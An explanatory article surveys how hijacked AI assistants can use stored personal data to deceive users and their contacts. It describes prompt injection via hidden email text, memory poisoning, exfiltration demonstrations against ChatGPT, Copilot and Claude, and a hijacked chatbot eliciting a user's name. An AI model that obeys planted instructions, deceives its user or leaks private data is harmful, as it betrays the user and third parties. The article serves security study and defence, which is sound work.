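# Personalized deception by hijacked AI assistants

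## What an assistant knows about its user, and what it means to hijack one

An AI assistant is an AI system that works for one person over time, with some access to that person's messages, files or accounts. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are the best known. Such chatbots used to start every conversation with no memory of earlier ones. As of the end of 2026, all three store information about their users between conversations and can carry out tasks as well as answer questions.

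Personalized deception by a hijacked assistant happens when an outsider takes control of the assistant and uses what it knows about its user to mislead her or the people around her. Two lines of research bear on it. Computer security researchers study how an outsider can redirect a language model, the text-producing core of an assistant, by planting text where the model will read it. The other line of research, on influence, is older. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tailored to you* that researchers had studied the effects of personalized systems in targeted advertising and content recommendation well before anyone personalized a language model.

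### How facts about a person reach the model

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind define personalization as the process by which an AI system adapts its behaviour to information that it has, or can infer, about one person. A language model adapts to its individual user when it replies, not in training. Each time the user sends a request, the software around the model assembles a text called the context, which contains the request, the conversation so far, the maker's standing instructions and anything else the software has looked up. The model produces its reply from that text. So an assistant "knows" that its user is short of money if the context already contains a sentence to that effect, or if the assistant can run a search that adds one.

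Giving an assistant information about its user can be very simple. In one arm of the DeepMind team's experiment, people talked to a chatbot on five consecutive days. The chatbot's only memory of earlier days was a summary of the conversations so far, which software wrote at the end of each day and added to the model's standing instructions the next day. In another arm, a model turned questionnaire answers into a character sketch, so that a score of 4 out of 5 on one scale became the phrase "often stays on task".

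Ruth Halloran, an invented example of a user, is 46 and keeps the books for a roofing firm in Ottawa. Gordon Pell owns the firm and approves every payment above 5,000 dollars, usually by replying "ok" to an email. Ruth's father lives in a care home. Her assistant, also invented, combines features that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic describe for theirs.

An assistant learns about its user most directly from the current conversation. When Ruth pastes in a letter from the tax office and asks how large the penalty will be, the assistant has the letter in its context, along with the firm's name and the deadline she missed. An assistant without memory would not have the letter in the next chat.

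An assistant's memory keeps some of what it learns about a user for later chats, either as a list of separate facts or as a summary that the software keeps revising. ChatGPT has had both. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the older version keeps a list of "saved memories", some added at the user's request and some because ChatGPT judges them useful, while the newer one continually updates a broader summary. Claude stores memories by topic while the chat is still going on. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, these include the user's role and projects, her communication preferences, and "the people and places in your work and life". Gemini generates what Google calls personalised insights from past chats. In November 2026 Google began to let users read and edit these in a "Memory summary". Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out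 Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*, reported that the summary sorts personal details into background, relationships, work, interests and preferences. Officially only adult subscribers in the United States have it, though Keverenge found it working on a free account abroad.

The makers differ in how they handle sensitive information. By default, Claude stores nothing about health, ethnicity, religion, politics or similar matters, and even users who opt in cannot make it store government ID numbers, criminal history, financial account numbers or immigration status. Google is less restrictive. Under its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Gemini may use sensitive information from a user's chats to personalize its replies when memory is on.

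An assistant can also search old conversations for details missing from its summaries. On Claude's paid plans, a user can ask what she discussed months ago, and the software finds the relevant passages and copies them into the context. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has drawn on all of a user's past conversations, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. Anthropic's limits on sensitive topics, described above, apply to what Claude writes into memory, but the chats themselves stay in the user's history, and the search covers all chats outside her separate project folders.

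Connected accounts hold the most information about a user, much of which the user never told the assistant. ChatGPT can link to Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Contacts and Google Drive. OpenAI states that information from these may feed ChatGPT's memory, and warns that it may include things the user considers sensitive. The technology site Notebookcheck reported that since late August 2026 paying users have been able to connect several Google accounts at once, so one conversation can cover a work inbox and a private one. According to OpenAI's *Outlook Email and Calendar apps in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can also search Outlook by sender, subject and date, read the full text of messages, and look up "relevant people" as well as saved contacts.

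Gemini can draw on about as much personal data. Connecting apps is off by default, but with the user's consent its Personal Intelligence feature draws on Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos and Google's search services. The phone app can also collect contacts and logs of calls and messages. In one example from Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, a user asked about a family van, and Gemini read a seven-digit number off a photograph and worked out the van's trim from old email. The audience for such features is growing. On 17 November, Google announced in *Put Gemini to work for you* (Woodward, 2026) that Tasks in Gemini, which carries out multi-step jobs across a user's apps, was now free in six countries. Google's *Meet Tasks in Gemini* lists them as the United States, Canada, Australia, India, Japan and Korea, and includes drafting replies and sending email among the jobs.

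Some of these jobs run unattended. An eligible ChatGPT user can set up a task that starts whenever a new message arrives in Gmail, optionally with conditions on the sender or subject. If Ruth has one that sorts supplier invoices, an email from a stranger can trigger it before she has seen the message.

Deleting a fact is harder than it looks because it may be stored in several places. If Ruth deletes a chat, ChatGPT or Claude can still keep a memory saved from it. If she disconnects Gmail, ChatGPT loses access to the mailbox but keeps the old conversations that quoted from it. Users can also move a profile between companies. Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* describes an import tool for this. The user asks her old assistant to summarize what it knows about her, such as a sibling's name, and pastes the answer into Gemini.

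### What Ruth's profile gives away

A user's profile is everything the assistant has stored about her or can look up. Three parts of it matter most to someone who wants to deceive her.

Her writing style is the easiest to underrate. To Gordon she writes without a greeting, puts the figure first and signs "R." To the care home she writes long, apologetic paragraphs. Her style depends on who is reading, so nobody could learn it from her public traces, but her sent mail contains hundreds of examples. AI companies now market the ability to imitate a user's style as a convenience. Gemini has a ready-made skill, a reusable set of instructions, that learns from the user's writing in her Google apps and produces a "custom voice card" for drafting in her tone. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a user who asks for an update to her manager,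 where Claude already has on file who the manager is and how she likes updates written. A forger could use the same knowledge just as well to write messages in the user's name.

From Ruth's mail, an assistant can work out that Gordon approves payments with a one-word reply and rarely asks questions when the payee is a known supplier. The calendar shows that he flies to Calgary on Thursday and will be out of reach until evening. Her chats show that her sister Anne is the one who always picks up the phone. Fraudsters who impersonate a colleague normally have to guess at relationships like these or spend weeks reading a stolen mailbox.

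The assistant also knows Ruth's worries, mostly from their conversations. She filed the firm's sales tax return late and has not told Gordon. The care home's fees are two months behind. She has asked the assistant about both more than once, late at night, and probably more frankly than she would ask anyone in the firm. In *The Memory Heist*, the developer Paul (2026) argues that people confide in assistants about everything from confidential work to relationship problems, and that the resulting history portrays them closely enough for blackmail, impersonation or getting past security questions. He bases this on the kind of data involved, and it seems right for someone who uses an assistant as Ruth does, though a person who only asks for recipes reveals much less.

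A profile may also hold things the user never said. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) examines the code and prompts of twelve open-source projects for personal AI agents. Systems that developers present as companions more often store the model's inferences about the user and the relationship, while those they present as assistants use the same memory mechanisms to track tasks. An inference such as "Ruth is afraid of losing her job" can be wrong, and Ruth may never have had the chance to correct it. The study did not cover commercial products, whose code is closed, so it is unknown how far the pattern extends to ChatGPT or Gemini.

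### How an outsider takes control

A hijacked assistant appears to serve its user but follows an outsider's instructions, whether for one reply or for months. The method researchers discuss most is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content the assistant reads, and the assistant follows them as if they came from its user.

Hijacking works because an assistant's context combines the user's requests with text written by other people. Suppose a supplier emails Ruth an invoice that contains a line in white type on a white background, addressed to any AI that processes the message. Ruth sees a normal invoice. When she asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the model receives her request and the full text of the email together, as a single sequence of text. Makers train their models to treat the request as an instruction and the email as material to work on, but both are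 ordinary language, and no hard barrier inside the model separates them. If the model takes the hidden line for an instruction, the sender controls that reply and any tools the assistant can use while producing it.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) is the early account of this kind of hijacking. Others had already shown that users could override a chatbot maker's instructions by typing in their own. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that someone other than the user could also supply such instructions, and called this indirect prompt injection. An attacker could put the instructions on a web page for a search tool to find, send them by email, or trick users into pasting them in. The researchers tested this on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and on mock applications they built with access to email, an address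 book and a simple memory.

In one of their sessions with Bing Chat, a hidden prompt told the model to get the user's real name and to persuade him without raising suspicion, but specified no technique. A researcher, playing the user, asked about tomorrow's weather. The chatbot answered, then asked whether he had plans, what work he did, and, once he had said he was a journalist, whether he wrote under his own name. After he shared an article and a name, it offered him a link to an exclusive online community, with a pitch based on his career and the interests he had just revealed. The model chose this personal approach itself. The researchers warned that the risk might be greater with personalized assistants, which would not need to ask for such details. The session illustrates the attack, with a researcher playing the victim and a model that is now more than three years old, but it does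 not show how often such attacks succeed, which later tests have measured.

Prompt injection by itself lasts only as long as the planted text stays in the context. Memory poisoning makes it last longer: an outsider causes the assistant to store a false or hostile memory, which then affects later conversations. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated an early form with one of their mock applications. An injected prompt made the model save part of the attack to its notes. They reset the model, and it behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory, at which point the attack took hold again. (The payload was harmless: the model started talking like a pirate.)

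A poisoned memory can be a false fact with no order in it, such as "The care home has changed its billing contact." An assistant that is faithfully trying to help Ruth will act on it. She may also have trouble finding the memory. OpenAI acknowledges that its memory summary can omit details and that the sources shown under a reply may not include every factor that shaped it.

A thief who has the password to Ruth's account can also read her profile and give the assistant orders as if he were her. A malicious add-on, a third-party extension that the user connects herself, can send data to an attacker or give the assistant instructions. Google warns that it neither monitors nor secures custom apps of this sort. The provider could be dishonest, or an intruder could breach it and might then hold the profiles of many users at once.

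### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

People use these three words loosely, and the experiments on AI influence do not all measure the same thing. Persuasion, the broadest of the three, covers any attempt to change what someone believes or does by communicating with them, including by giving them good reasons. If Ruth's assistant says she should tell Gordon now because the penalty grows every month, it is both persuading her and helping her.

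Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgment, for instance through panic, guilt or flattery. It can consist entirely of true statements. An assistant that brought up the unpaid care fees every time Ruth hesitated over a loan offer would be manipulating her, even if the figures were correct.

Deception means purposely causing someone to believe something false. Philosophers disagree about whether a language model can have purposes, but a hijacked assistant can be used to deceive either way, because the outsider directing it certainly has a purpose. The false belief may be about a fact, such as a bank account number, or about the assistant itself. Ruth takes her assistant's advice partly because she thinks it works for her, and that belief is false once someone else is directing it, even if each statement it makes is accurate. For example, it could steer her toward a particular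 lender using only accurate but selectively chosen comparisons, and still deceive her about whose interests the choice served.

The distinctions affect how far a finding generalizes. A study of political arguments measures persuasion, often with sincere arguments. Its result applies to fraud only to the extent that the same skill works when the claim is false and the listener's own savings are at stake.

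### Two people to deceive

The victim may be Ruth, or it may be someone who trusts Ruth, and the two cases draw on different parts of the profile.

When Ruth is the target, the outsider's main advantage is that she already trusts the assistant. She confides in it, consults it about the tax return, and has no reason to check who is behind a given answer. The outsider can also use her worries to decide how to pressure her. Her writing style is of little use, since deceiving her doesn't require impersonating her.

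When the target is Gordon or Anne instead, the message has to sound like Ruth, fit what she and Gordon were discussing last week, and ask for something she would plausibly ask for. If the assistant can send mail, the message also comes from her real address, so the usual advice to check the sender does not help. OpenAI tells users of its Outlook connection to confirm the mailbox and recipients before they approve a send. That is a sensible safeguard as long as a person reviews the request and the hijacked assistant has not persuaded her to approve the message.

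These second victims have not agreed to any of this. Gordon may never have used an AI assistant, but because he wrote to Ruth, hers holds a record of his travel plans and his habit of approving payments in one word. Google states that Gemini processes personal data about other people when it summarizes an email from a named contact. Under contextual integrity, a principle from privacy scholarship, information should flow only in ways that fit the setting where someone shared it. There can also be many second victims. In another demonstration by Greshake and colleagues, a mock email assistant received a message with hidden instructions, read its user's address book and forwarded the message to the people in it, where other assistants might read it and do the same.

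### Reading the numbers

Researchers report the strength of such influence as a persuasion effect, which is the change in belief or choice that a message causes, measured against a comparison group that saw a different message or none. They often give it in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. If 40 percent of the comparison group would take a loan and 44 percent of those who talked to the assistant would, the effect is 4 percentage points. The same effect is a relative increase of 10 percent, which sounds larger. When people rate their agreement on a scale from 0 to 100, researchers also report effects in "points", which are steps on the scale rather than shares of people.

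An odds ratio compares odds, and the odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not:

$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}$$

with $p_1$ the share of people who agree after the message under test and $p_0$ the share in the comparison group. If half of one group agrees, the odds are 1; if 60 percent of the other group does, the odds are 1.5, and so is the odds ratio. It is easy to misread that as "50 percent more people agreed", when the actual increase was a fifth. The starting level matters as well. From a base of 5 percent, the same odds ratio of 1.5 takes agreement only to about 7.3 percent.

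In research on phishing (fraudulent messages that try to get the recipient to follow a link or give up a secret), the click rate is the share of recipients who follow the link. If 200 employees receive a fake invoice notice and 24 click, the click rate is 12 percent. Some researchers instead divide by the number of people who opened the message, which gives a higher figure for the same campaign. After the click, most frauds still need the victim to type in a password or approve a payment.

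## Three views of where the danger lies

Suppose an outsider has hijacked Ruth Halloran's assistant and wants her firm's money. He could have the assistant exploit her fear about a late tax return. He could have it put one false bank account number in an otherwise ordinary, impersonal answer. Or he could have it forward the firm's mail to him without trying to influence Ruth.

Writers disagree about where the main danger lies. On the profile view, it lies in what the assistant knows about its user, because an outsider can use that to work out what will persuade that person. On the channel view, it lies in the trust people already place in their own assistant, and personal details add little. On the theft view, which is common among security engineers, a greater danger than persuasion is that a hijacked assistant can steal data or act in the user's name without convincing anyone. The views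 differ in emphasis, and some writers give arguments for more than one.

### The profile view

*The AI Is the Phisher*, by Zvika Babo and Gabi Nakibly of the security firm Radware, starts with the reasons ordinary phishing fails. The email arrives unasked, often at the wrong time, and many recipients ignore it because it has nothing to do with them. With a hijacked assistant, the user starts the conversation and is waiting for the answer. The assistant may know her preferences, past requests, workplace and way of writing, and can fit the deception to them. The warning signs that employers teach, such as unknown senders and misspelled web addresses, don't appear when her own assistant gives her the link. Babo and Nakibly demonstrated the attack with ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. OpenAI replied, through the company that handles its bug reports, that they had not shown how the attack differed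 from other ways of getting a victim to open a malicious file.

A profile may become more useful over time. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that details a person shares for separate tasks can reveal more when combined, and that a request for information can become more persuasive once trust has developed. They imagine a user who repeatedly talks to an assistant about her conflicts with other people. She gradually reveals her relationships and insecurities, which the system could exploit to narrow her choices toward a hidden goal. They are concerned with AI use in general, whether or not an outsider is involved, and they present this as a mechanism to test.

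Ruth's case shows how such a combination might work. The late tax return, the unpaid care fees and Gordon's flight to Calgary came up in different places for different reasons. Someone who put them together could send her a message on Thursday afternoon, when she cannot reach Gordon, saying that she can settle the penalty quietly if she pays today.

*A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) goes further and warns that a compromised agent could compile the profile itself. It could study what the user types across many sessions, infer things she never mentioned, such as an illness or an undisclosed relationship, and tailor misinformation to them. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) add an emotional route, which they call the "companionship attack vector". An assistant that remembers birthdays and relatives' names may come to seem like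 a friend, and people feel obligations to friends. They partly support this with a two-month study in which companion robots engaged children more when they had a lasting memory, but greater engagement doesn't show that users would hand over money.

The profile view is most concrete when the target is someone who trusts the user. Fortune (2024) reported that Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security firm Zenity, had presented five ways to abuse Copilot, all of which relied on its intended use of fetching information from a person's own workspace. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) describes a longer attack of this kind, which the security firm Barracuda built two years later. The attacker begins with access to one employee's mailbox and asks Copilot who the executives are and what they have been discussing. Copilot then drafts an email to the chief executive in the employee's style. The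 executive follows a link to an invoice, and a server in between captures the login session. From the executive's mailbox, a single prompt produces a briefing on unpaid invoices and pending transfers, including a wire transfer of 247,500 dollars that needs only final approval. Copilot drafts a note asking the finance team to update the recipient's bank details first. The note comes from the executive's real address, concerns a real payment and sounds like the executive.

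That was a proof of concept, so it doesn't show how often a finance team would comply. Barracuda concluded that the assistant gave the attacker no new privileges and mainly reduced the time and skill needed. A patient thief could have read both mailboxes himself. But the time saved could matter a lot to someone running the same fraud against hundreds of firms.

The profile view holds that an assistant with a profile will do more damage than the same assistant without one. This assumes that the outsider's instructions can get the model to choose well from everything it knows, usually without the outsider there to guide it. It also assumes that the choice changes what people do even when they already trust the source, and that mistakes in the profile don't give the fraud away. If the assistant consoled Ruth about her mother's care home when it is her father who lives in one, a message with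 no personal details would have served the outsider better.

Only one of Babo and Nakibly's three reasons is about personal knowledge. The other two, good timing and the user's trust, would remain even if the assistant knew nothing about her. In the demonstration, a user asked for the cheapest wireless headphones on Amazon and received a matching fake shopping page. The assistant based the page on the request the user had just typed, which a chatbot with no memory could do.

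### The channel view

The channel view keeps the arguments about timing and trust but drops the one about personal knowledge. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) explains the psychology behind it. People who get an unexpected email act as gatekeepers and ask whether it is safe, but once they have given an assistant a job, they act more like managers and ask whether the job is done. A hijacked assistant therefore reports to its user as an insider and avoids the defences she keeps for strangers.

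Their experiment gives this view some support. They had 303 people carry out tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with the help of assistants that the researchers had compromised. Of those who saw only a one-time warning at the start, 8.6 percent noticed anything wrong. The attacks were fixed in advance and did not draw on what individual participants feared or trusted. So a deception does not need a profile of its target to go unnoticed by most people, at least in a study of this kind. But the researchers did not test a tailored version for comparison, so their result leaves open how much a profile would add. They list attacks that learn a particular user's pattern of trust as future work.

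Holders of the channel view can cite persuasion trials to support this. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), reports the largest, with almost 77,000 participants. Giving the model information about the person added 0.43 percentage points to its persuasion effect, whereas telling it to argue with facts and evidence added 2.29. If information persuades better than intimacy, a hijacked assistant is well placed to deceive, because people go to it for information. Ruth would probably believe a false account number more readily if it came with a plausible invoice date and reference than if it came with sympathy about her father.

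However, the trial measured political opinions, and nobody in it stood to lose money. It can suggest that personal details add little, as the channel view holds. But it didn't test the view's other claim, that trust in one's own assistant adds much, because the participants had no history with the chatbot that argued with them.

Leibo and colleagues, whose companionship argument supports the profile view, also describe an "institutional attack vector" that supports this one. Some deceptions don't need a long relationship, because the attacker only has to imitate a person or institution convincingly for a moment. Examples include a phone call about an emergency in a relative's cloned voice, or a chatbot that copies a bank's writing style. A hijacked assistant has an easier task than either, because it really is the assistant that Ruth consults every day. The phone caller still has to know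 whose voice to clone, so a little personal knowledge can be essential, and the dispute is about what the rest of the profile adds.

On this view, a false answer from a trusted assistant works about as well without tailoring as with it. This assumes that people trust an assistant with a payment much as they trust it with a stack of CVs. It also assumes that an average result applies to everyone. Li, Jiang and Liu warn that an average can hide a subgroup that is harmed, and someone with a secret tax problem may belong to such a subgroup.

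A further assumption is that personal details serve only to choose arguments, as they do in a persuasion trial, where the topic is already settled. In a fraud, they also help to choose what to ask for. An outsider who knows which supplier the roofing firm owes, how much and by when can make a believable request even in plain language. A trial that compares arguments on a fixed topic will not measure this use of the profile.

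### The theft view

On the theft view, attention to the user's state of mind is a distraction. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) concerns an assistant that operates a web browser on the user's behalf. OpenAI explains that the attacker targets the agent inside the browser "instead of phishing humans". The company trained a model to search for such attacks, and it found one that works without deceiving the user. The attacker sends the user an email containing hidden instructions. Later, the user asks the assistant to write an out-of-office reply. The assistant comes across the email, treats the instructions as genuine and sends a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. OpenAI lists forwarding sensitive mail, sending money and deleting files among the other possible results.

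Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term prompt injection, writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that an assistant is open to data theft if it can read private data, takes in content that strangers may have written, and can send information out. Access to email can provide all three. In his example, a stranger emails the assistant and says that Willison wants it to forward his password-reset emails and then delete them from his inbox. Willison might not find out until he had lost the accounts.

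The same reasoning appears in official advice. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that designers should take the worst case to be whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the assistant's tools. By that measure, the danger depends on whether the assistant can send mail, move money or open files, not on how charming or well informed it is.

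Some evidence suggests that attackers think this way too. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the attacks the company sees people develop against ChatGPT most often try to make it pass secret information from a conversation to a third party. OpenAI does not separate criminals' attempts from security researchers' demonstrations, so this may partly reflect what researchers like to demonstrate. Radware (2026) itself announced a way to take data out of ChatGPT without the user clicking anything, eight days before Babo and Nakibly reported their phishing attack to Microsoft.

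OpenAI also says that most attempts it knows of fail because the model refuses. The most effective ones increasingly resemble the tricks fraudsters play on people, with a believable story and a claim to authority. So theft from an assistant often does involve persuasion, directed at the model.

People who hold this view claim that an outsider can do serious harm without the user's help. To rank persuasion below theft, they also have to assume that the assistant has the necessary permissions, that no check stops it, and that what it can reach is worth more than what a deceived person would hand over. Any of these assumptions can be wrong. If an agent has to ask the user before it sends an email or completes a purchase, as OpenAI intends its own agent to do, the outsider still has to persuade the user. Willison's own list of ways to get data out includes a link that the user has to click.

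Some valuable things are beyond the assistant's reach. Babo and Nakibly stress that a fake page can collect a password or card number that the assistant never had. Gordon's approval isn't in any file either, so someone has to get him to type "ok".

Attacks may also shift from theft towards deception as makers improve their defences. Willison notes that vendors promptly fixed almost all of the data-stealing attacks he has collected, usually by blocking the route through which the data left. An outsider who can influence what the assistant writes, but cannot make it send anything, can only try to manipulate the user.

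### A chain of three factors

A short calculation helps to show where these views conflict. For a hijacked assistant to cause harm by deception, an outsider has to gain control of it, someone has to act on its message, and the action has to cost something. The expected loss from one attempt is the product of the three:

$$L = c \times a \times h$$

Here $c$ is the chance that the outsider gains control, $a$ is the chance that the user (or a contact such as Gordon) acts on the message once he has it, and $h$ is the average loss when they do. The value of the profile to the outsider is the difference between this product with the profile and without it:

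$$V = c_1 a_1 h_1 - c_0 a_0 h_0$$

where the subscript 1 means that the assistant has a profile of its user and 0 means that it does not.

The figures in this example are invented. An outsider emails 1,000 people who use AI assistants, and each email contains hidden instructions to supply a false account number for the user's next payment. The instructions hijack 2 percent of the assistants, or 20. Without profiles of the users, 10 percent of those 20 users pay the false account, and the average payment is 3,000 dollars. The outsider receives two payments totaling 6,000 dollars, or 6 dollars per email sent. With profiles, the assistants can name a supplier that the user really owes and wait for a larger bill, so 15 percent pay and the average payment is 5,000 dollars. The outsider then receives three payments totaling 15,000 dollars, or 15 dollars per email. The profiles are worth 9 dollars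 per email to him.

If the profile had raised only the share of people who pay, the total loss would have been 9,000 dollars, a rise of 3,000 instead of 9,000. An experiment that measured only whether people comply would therefore have captured a third of the profile's effect on losses. The rest comes from larger payments, alone and in combination with the higher share.

Someone who holds the channel or theft view would put different numbers into the same chain. The table keeps the number of hijacked assistants at 20, and its figures are again invented.

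| View | Chance that someone acts, without and with a profile | Loss each time, without and with (dollars) | Total loss, without and with (dollars) | Value of the profile (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | 10%, 15% | 3,000, 5,000 | 6,000, 15,000 | 9,000 |
| Channel | 40%, 42% | 3,000, 3,000 | 24,000, 25,200 | 1,200 |
| Theft | 100%, 100% (nobody has to be persuaded) | 1,500, 2,000 | 30,000, 40,000 | 10,000 |

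The profile and channel views differ mainly over $a$. On the channel view, so many people act on a plain message that tailoring it adds little. The total loss is still larger than on the profile view, so a small value for the profile does not mean people are safe. Holders of the channel view must also assume that the profile does not raise $h$ by much, and the persuasion trials they usually cite do not address that.

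On the theft view, no person has to act, so $a$ drops out. The profile still matters because it is part of what the outsider steals, and the more an assistant stores, the more there is to steal. Someone who thinks personalized persuasion is overrated may therefore still have good reason to want assistants to remember less.

Every loss in the table is proportional to the control factor $c$, which was kept the same in every row for simplicity. In practice, an assistant with a rich profile often has more connected accounts, and so more places where an outsider can plant instructions. Some instructions are probably also easier to get past a model than others. An order to send tax documents to a stranger looks suspicious, while a sentence saying that the care home has a new billing contact looks like ordinary mail. OpenAI says that catching well-developed injections with a filter becomes as hard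 as detecting a lie. If so, an outsider might succeed more often with a quiet deception than with an open theft, which would count against the theft view.

The chain also describes a single attempt, whereas a poisoned memory can produce many. If each attempt independently has a chance $a$ of working, the chance that at least one of $n$ works is $1-(1-a)^n$, or about 41 percent for five attempts at 10 percent each. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, since a user who has recognized one false message may distrust the next.

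### What experiments should find

The most direct test would give people the same hijacked assistant, with or without a profile of them, and count how many do what it asks. If the profile view is right, people whose assistant has a profile should comply clearly more often, or lose more when they do, and the gap should widen as the assistant learns more about them. If the channel view is right, compliance should be high and nearly equal in both groups. A small gap with low compliance would count against both views, because it would mean that neither personal knowledge nor trust in the assistant had much effect.

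Another test would send the same message from different sources, such as the person's own assistant, an unfamiliar chatbot or a stranger using email. If the channel view is right, compliance should fall sharply when the message doesn't come from the person's own assistant. If a stranger with a detailed profile got almost as much compliance as the assistant, that would favour the profile view. Trials of phishing emails come close to testing the stranger's case, since the senders have personal details but no trusted assistant to speak through.

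If the theft view is right, security testers who control assistants that can read mail and make payments, and who are free to choose their methods, should mostly take data or money directly. Forbidding them to deceive the user should reduce their success only slightly. If every payment and outgoing message needs the user's approval, the same testers should turn to deception. How often they then succeed would depend on $a$, the factor on which the profile and channel views disagree.

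Personal knowledge and trust may also strengthen each other. Ruth might ignore a stranger who mentioned the care fees, and might check a new account number that her assistant gave without explanation, yet pay if the assistant linked the new account to the care fees. Studies that test each factor separately could find small effects and miss the combined one. Neither Hackenburg and colleagues nor Li, Dai and colleagues tested the two factors together.

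## How reliably outsiders can take control of an assistant that holds personal data

By January 2026, Babo and Nakibly of the security vendor Radware could hijack Microsoft's Copilot and OpenAI's ChatGPT and use the information these assistants held about a user against that user. They hid instructions in a shared document or in an email to someone whose assistant could read the mailbox. When the user then made an ordinary request, the assistant read the instructions while carrying it out.

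In one version of the attack, the assistant answered the user's search for headphones with a link to the fake shopping page described earlier. The researchers had decided in advance what the page should ask for, including a password, a shipping address and card details. The assistant came up with the shopping disguise, and the researchers think it could have imitated a bank if the user had asked about banking. For the deception to work, the user still had to click the link, open the file it downloaded and type in the details.

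The other version needed less from the user, who asked for help with a finance report. While reading the report, the assistant also gathered facts from its memory and connected accounts, put them in a file and presented that file as the answer. Opening the file sent the facts to the researchers' server. In the demonstrations, these included a home address, a phone number, a workplace, and when the user usually visited a café and came home.

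The researchers reported the attack to Microsoft on 16 January, and Microsoft passed the report to its product team. On 31 January, the researchers reported it to OpenAI through Bugcrowd, which handles OpenAI's bug reports. Four days later, Bugcrowd classified the report as not applicable and relayed the objection that the researchers had not distinguished the attack from other malicious-file tricks. The researchers replied with their points about timing, trust and personal context, and received no further response. When they later retried the attack, it no longer worked on either product, which suggests that both companies had blocked the routes it used.

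OpenAI's objection is fair about the last step, which is the same as in ordinary phishing. But a stranger who sends a malicious file first has to get the victim to take it seriously, and here the assistant did that for him. Radware did not measure whether people open such files more readily when their own assistant supplies them, and the profile and channel views both depend on this. It also reported no victims and no success rate. It did show that an outsider could take control of two widely used assistants and then exploit personal context, at least until the companies changed something.

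### Getting facts out of Claude's memory

Six months later, Paul got personal facts out of Claude's ordinary chat assistant when it visited a website he controlled. The user did not have to open a file.

Anthropic had foreseen this risk. A web address can carry stolen information to the site's owner, so Claude's browsing tool opened only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from a page it had already opened. Willison (2026) wrote that the design had impressed him and that Paul had found a hole in it. The links were the weak point, because a site's owner decides what it links to.

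Paul also had to get Claude to cooperate. Simple injections worked unreliably, so he wrote a believable reason into his site for asking whom the visiting assistant worked for. Claude then passed on his full name, his employer and his home town, which is a common answer to a security question. The visible conversation showed no sign of this. A week after Paul published his account, Baba Aissa's *« Les gens leur confient tout »* (2026) reported that Anthropic had fixed the flaw.

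Paul ran his test on himself, so it has no success rate either. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* that a researcher tricked Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, into running an attacker's code up to 80 percent of the time, and that Anthropic answered that the tool was working as designed. The 80 percent presumably comes from the conditions most favourable to the attack, and a programming tool usually handles source code rather than someone's private mail.

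Researchers often discover such flaws. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. The flaws that Radware and Paul found can no longer be exploited, so at any moment users are mostly exposed to flaws that nobody has reported yet. The success rate of one known attack doesn't show how many unreported flaws exist.

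### What has to go right for a planted memory

Memory poisoning can make a single email affect an assistant for months, but more steps have to succeed than in a hijack that lasts for one reply. Suppose a stranger emails Ruth Halloran a note saying that the care home has a new billing contact. For the attack to work, her assistant has to save this as a fact about her affairs rather than as something an email claimed. Weeks later, when she asks how to pay the overdue fees, the software has to retrieve that memory and add it to the context. The model then has to rely on it, even though her mailbox may contain an older invoice with different details.

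An attack can fail at the storing, recalling or acting step. Several research teams measured these steps separately in 2026, and the results differ enough that the figure for one step is a poor guide to how often the whole attack succeeds.

### Storing

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) hid false memories in documents such as news articles, legal filings and scientific papers. Their attacker cannot see the user's memory or take part in her later conversations, and depends on her giving the document to her assistant. The researchers used one reusable text for every attack. A language model wrote and revised it, using a second model's explanations of why earlier versions failed. They tested it on 700 pairs of a document and a false memory. In 500 of these, the attacker wanted to change what the assistant says, and in the other 200, what it does with its tools.

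OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stored 99.8 percent of the malicious memories meant to change what it says. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2 percent of those, and only 6.5 percent of the ones meant to change what it does. Claude more often refused attacks openly, while other models tended to ignore a failed attack without comment.

The same model can be easy or fairly hard to poison, depending on how the product presents documents and memories to it. When a separate program, rather than the model talking to the user, decided what to save, the rate for conversational memories fell from 99.8 to 75.0 percent with GPT-5.5 and from 64.2 to 13.6 percent with Claude. GPT-5.5 also stored fewer false memories when the researchers ran it in set-ups modelled on Claude's and Gemini's.

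Success also depends on the attacker's effort. The researchers tried a simpler attack from earlier work, which disguises the false memory as a user's review. When the models managed their own memory, the two OpenAI models stored fewer than 5 percent of the false memories and Claude stored none. Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4-Pro stored between 62 and 79 percent of the conversational ones.

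False memories that promoted a product were among the easiest to plant, while invented facts about the user and instructions to leak data tended to be harder. This is mildly reassuring, since a fraudster would gain more from a false fact about Ruth than from a false brand preference.

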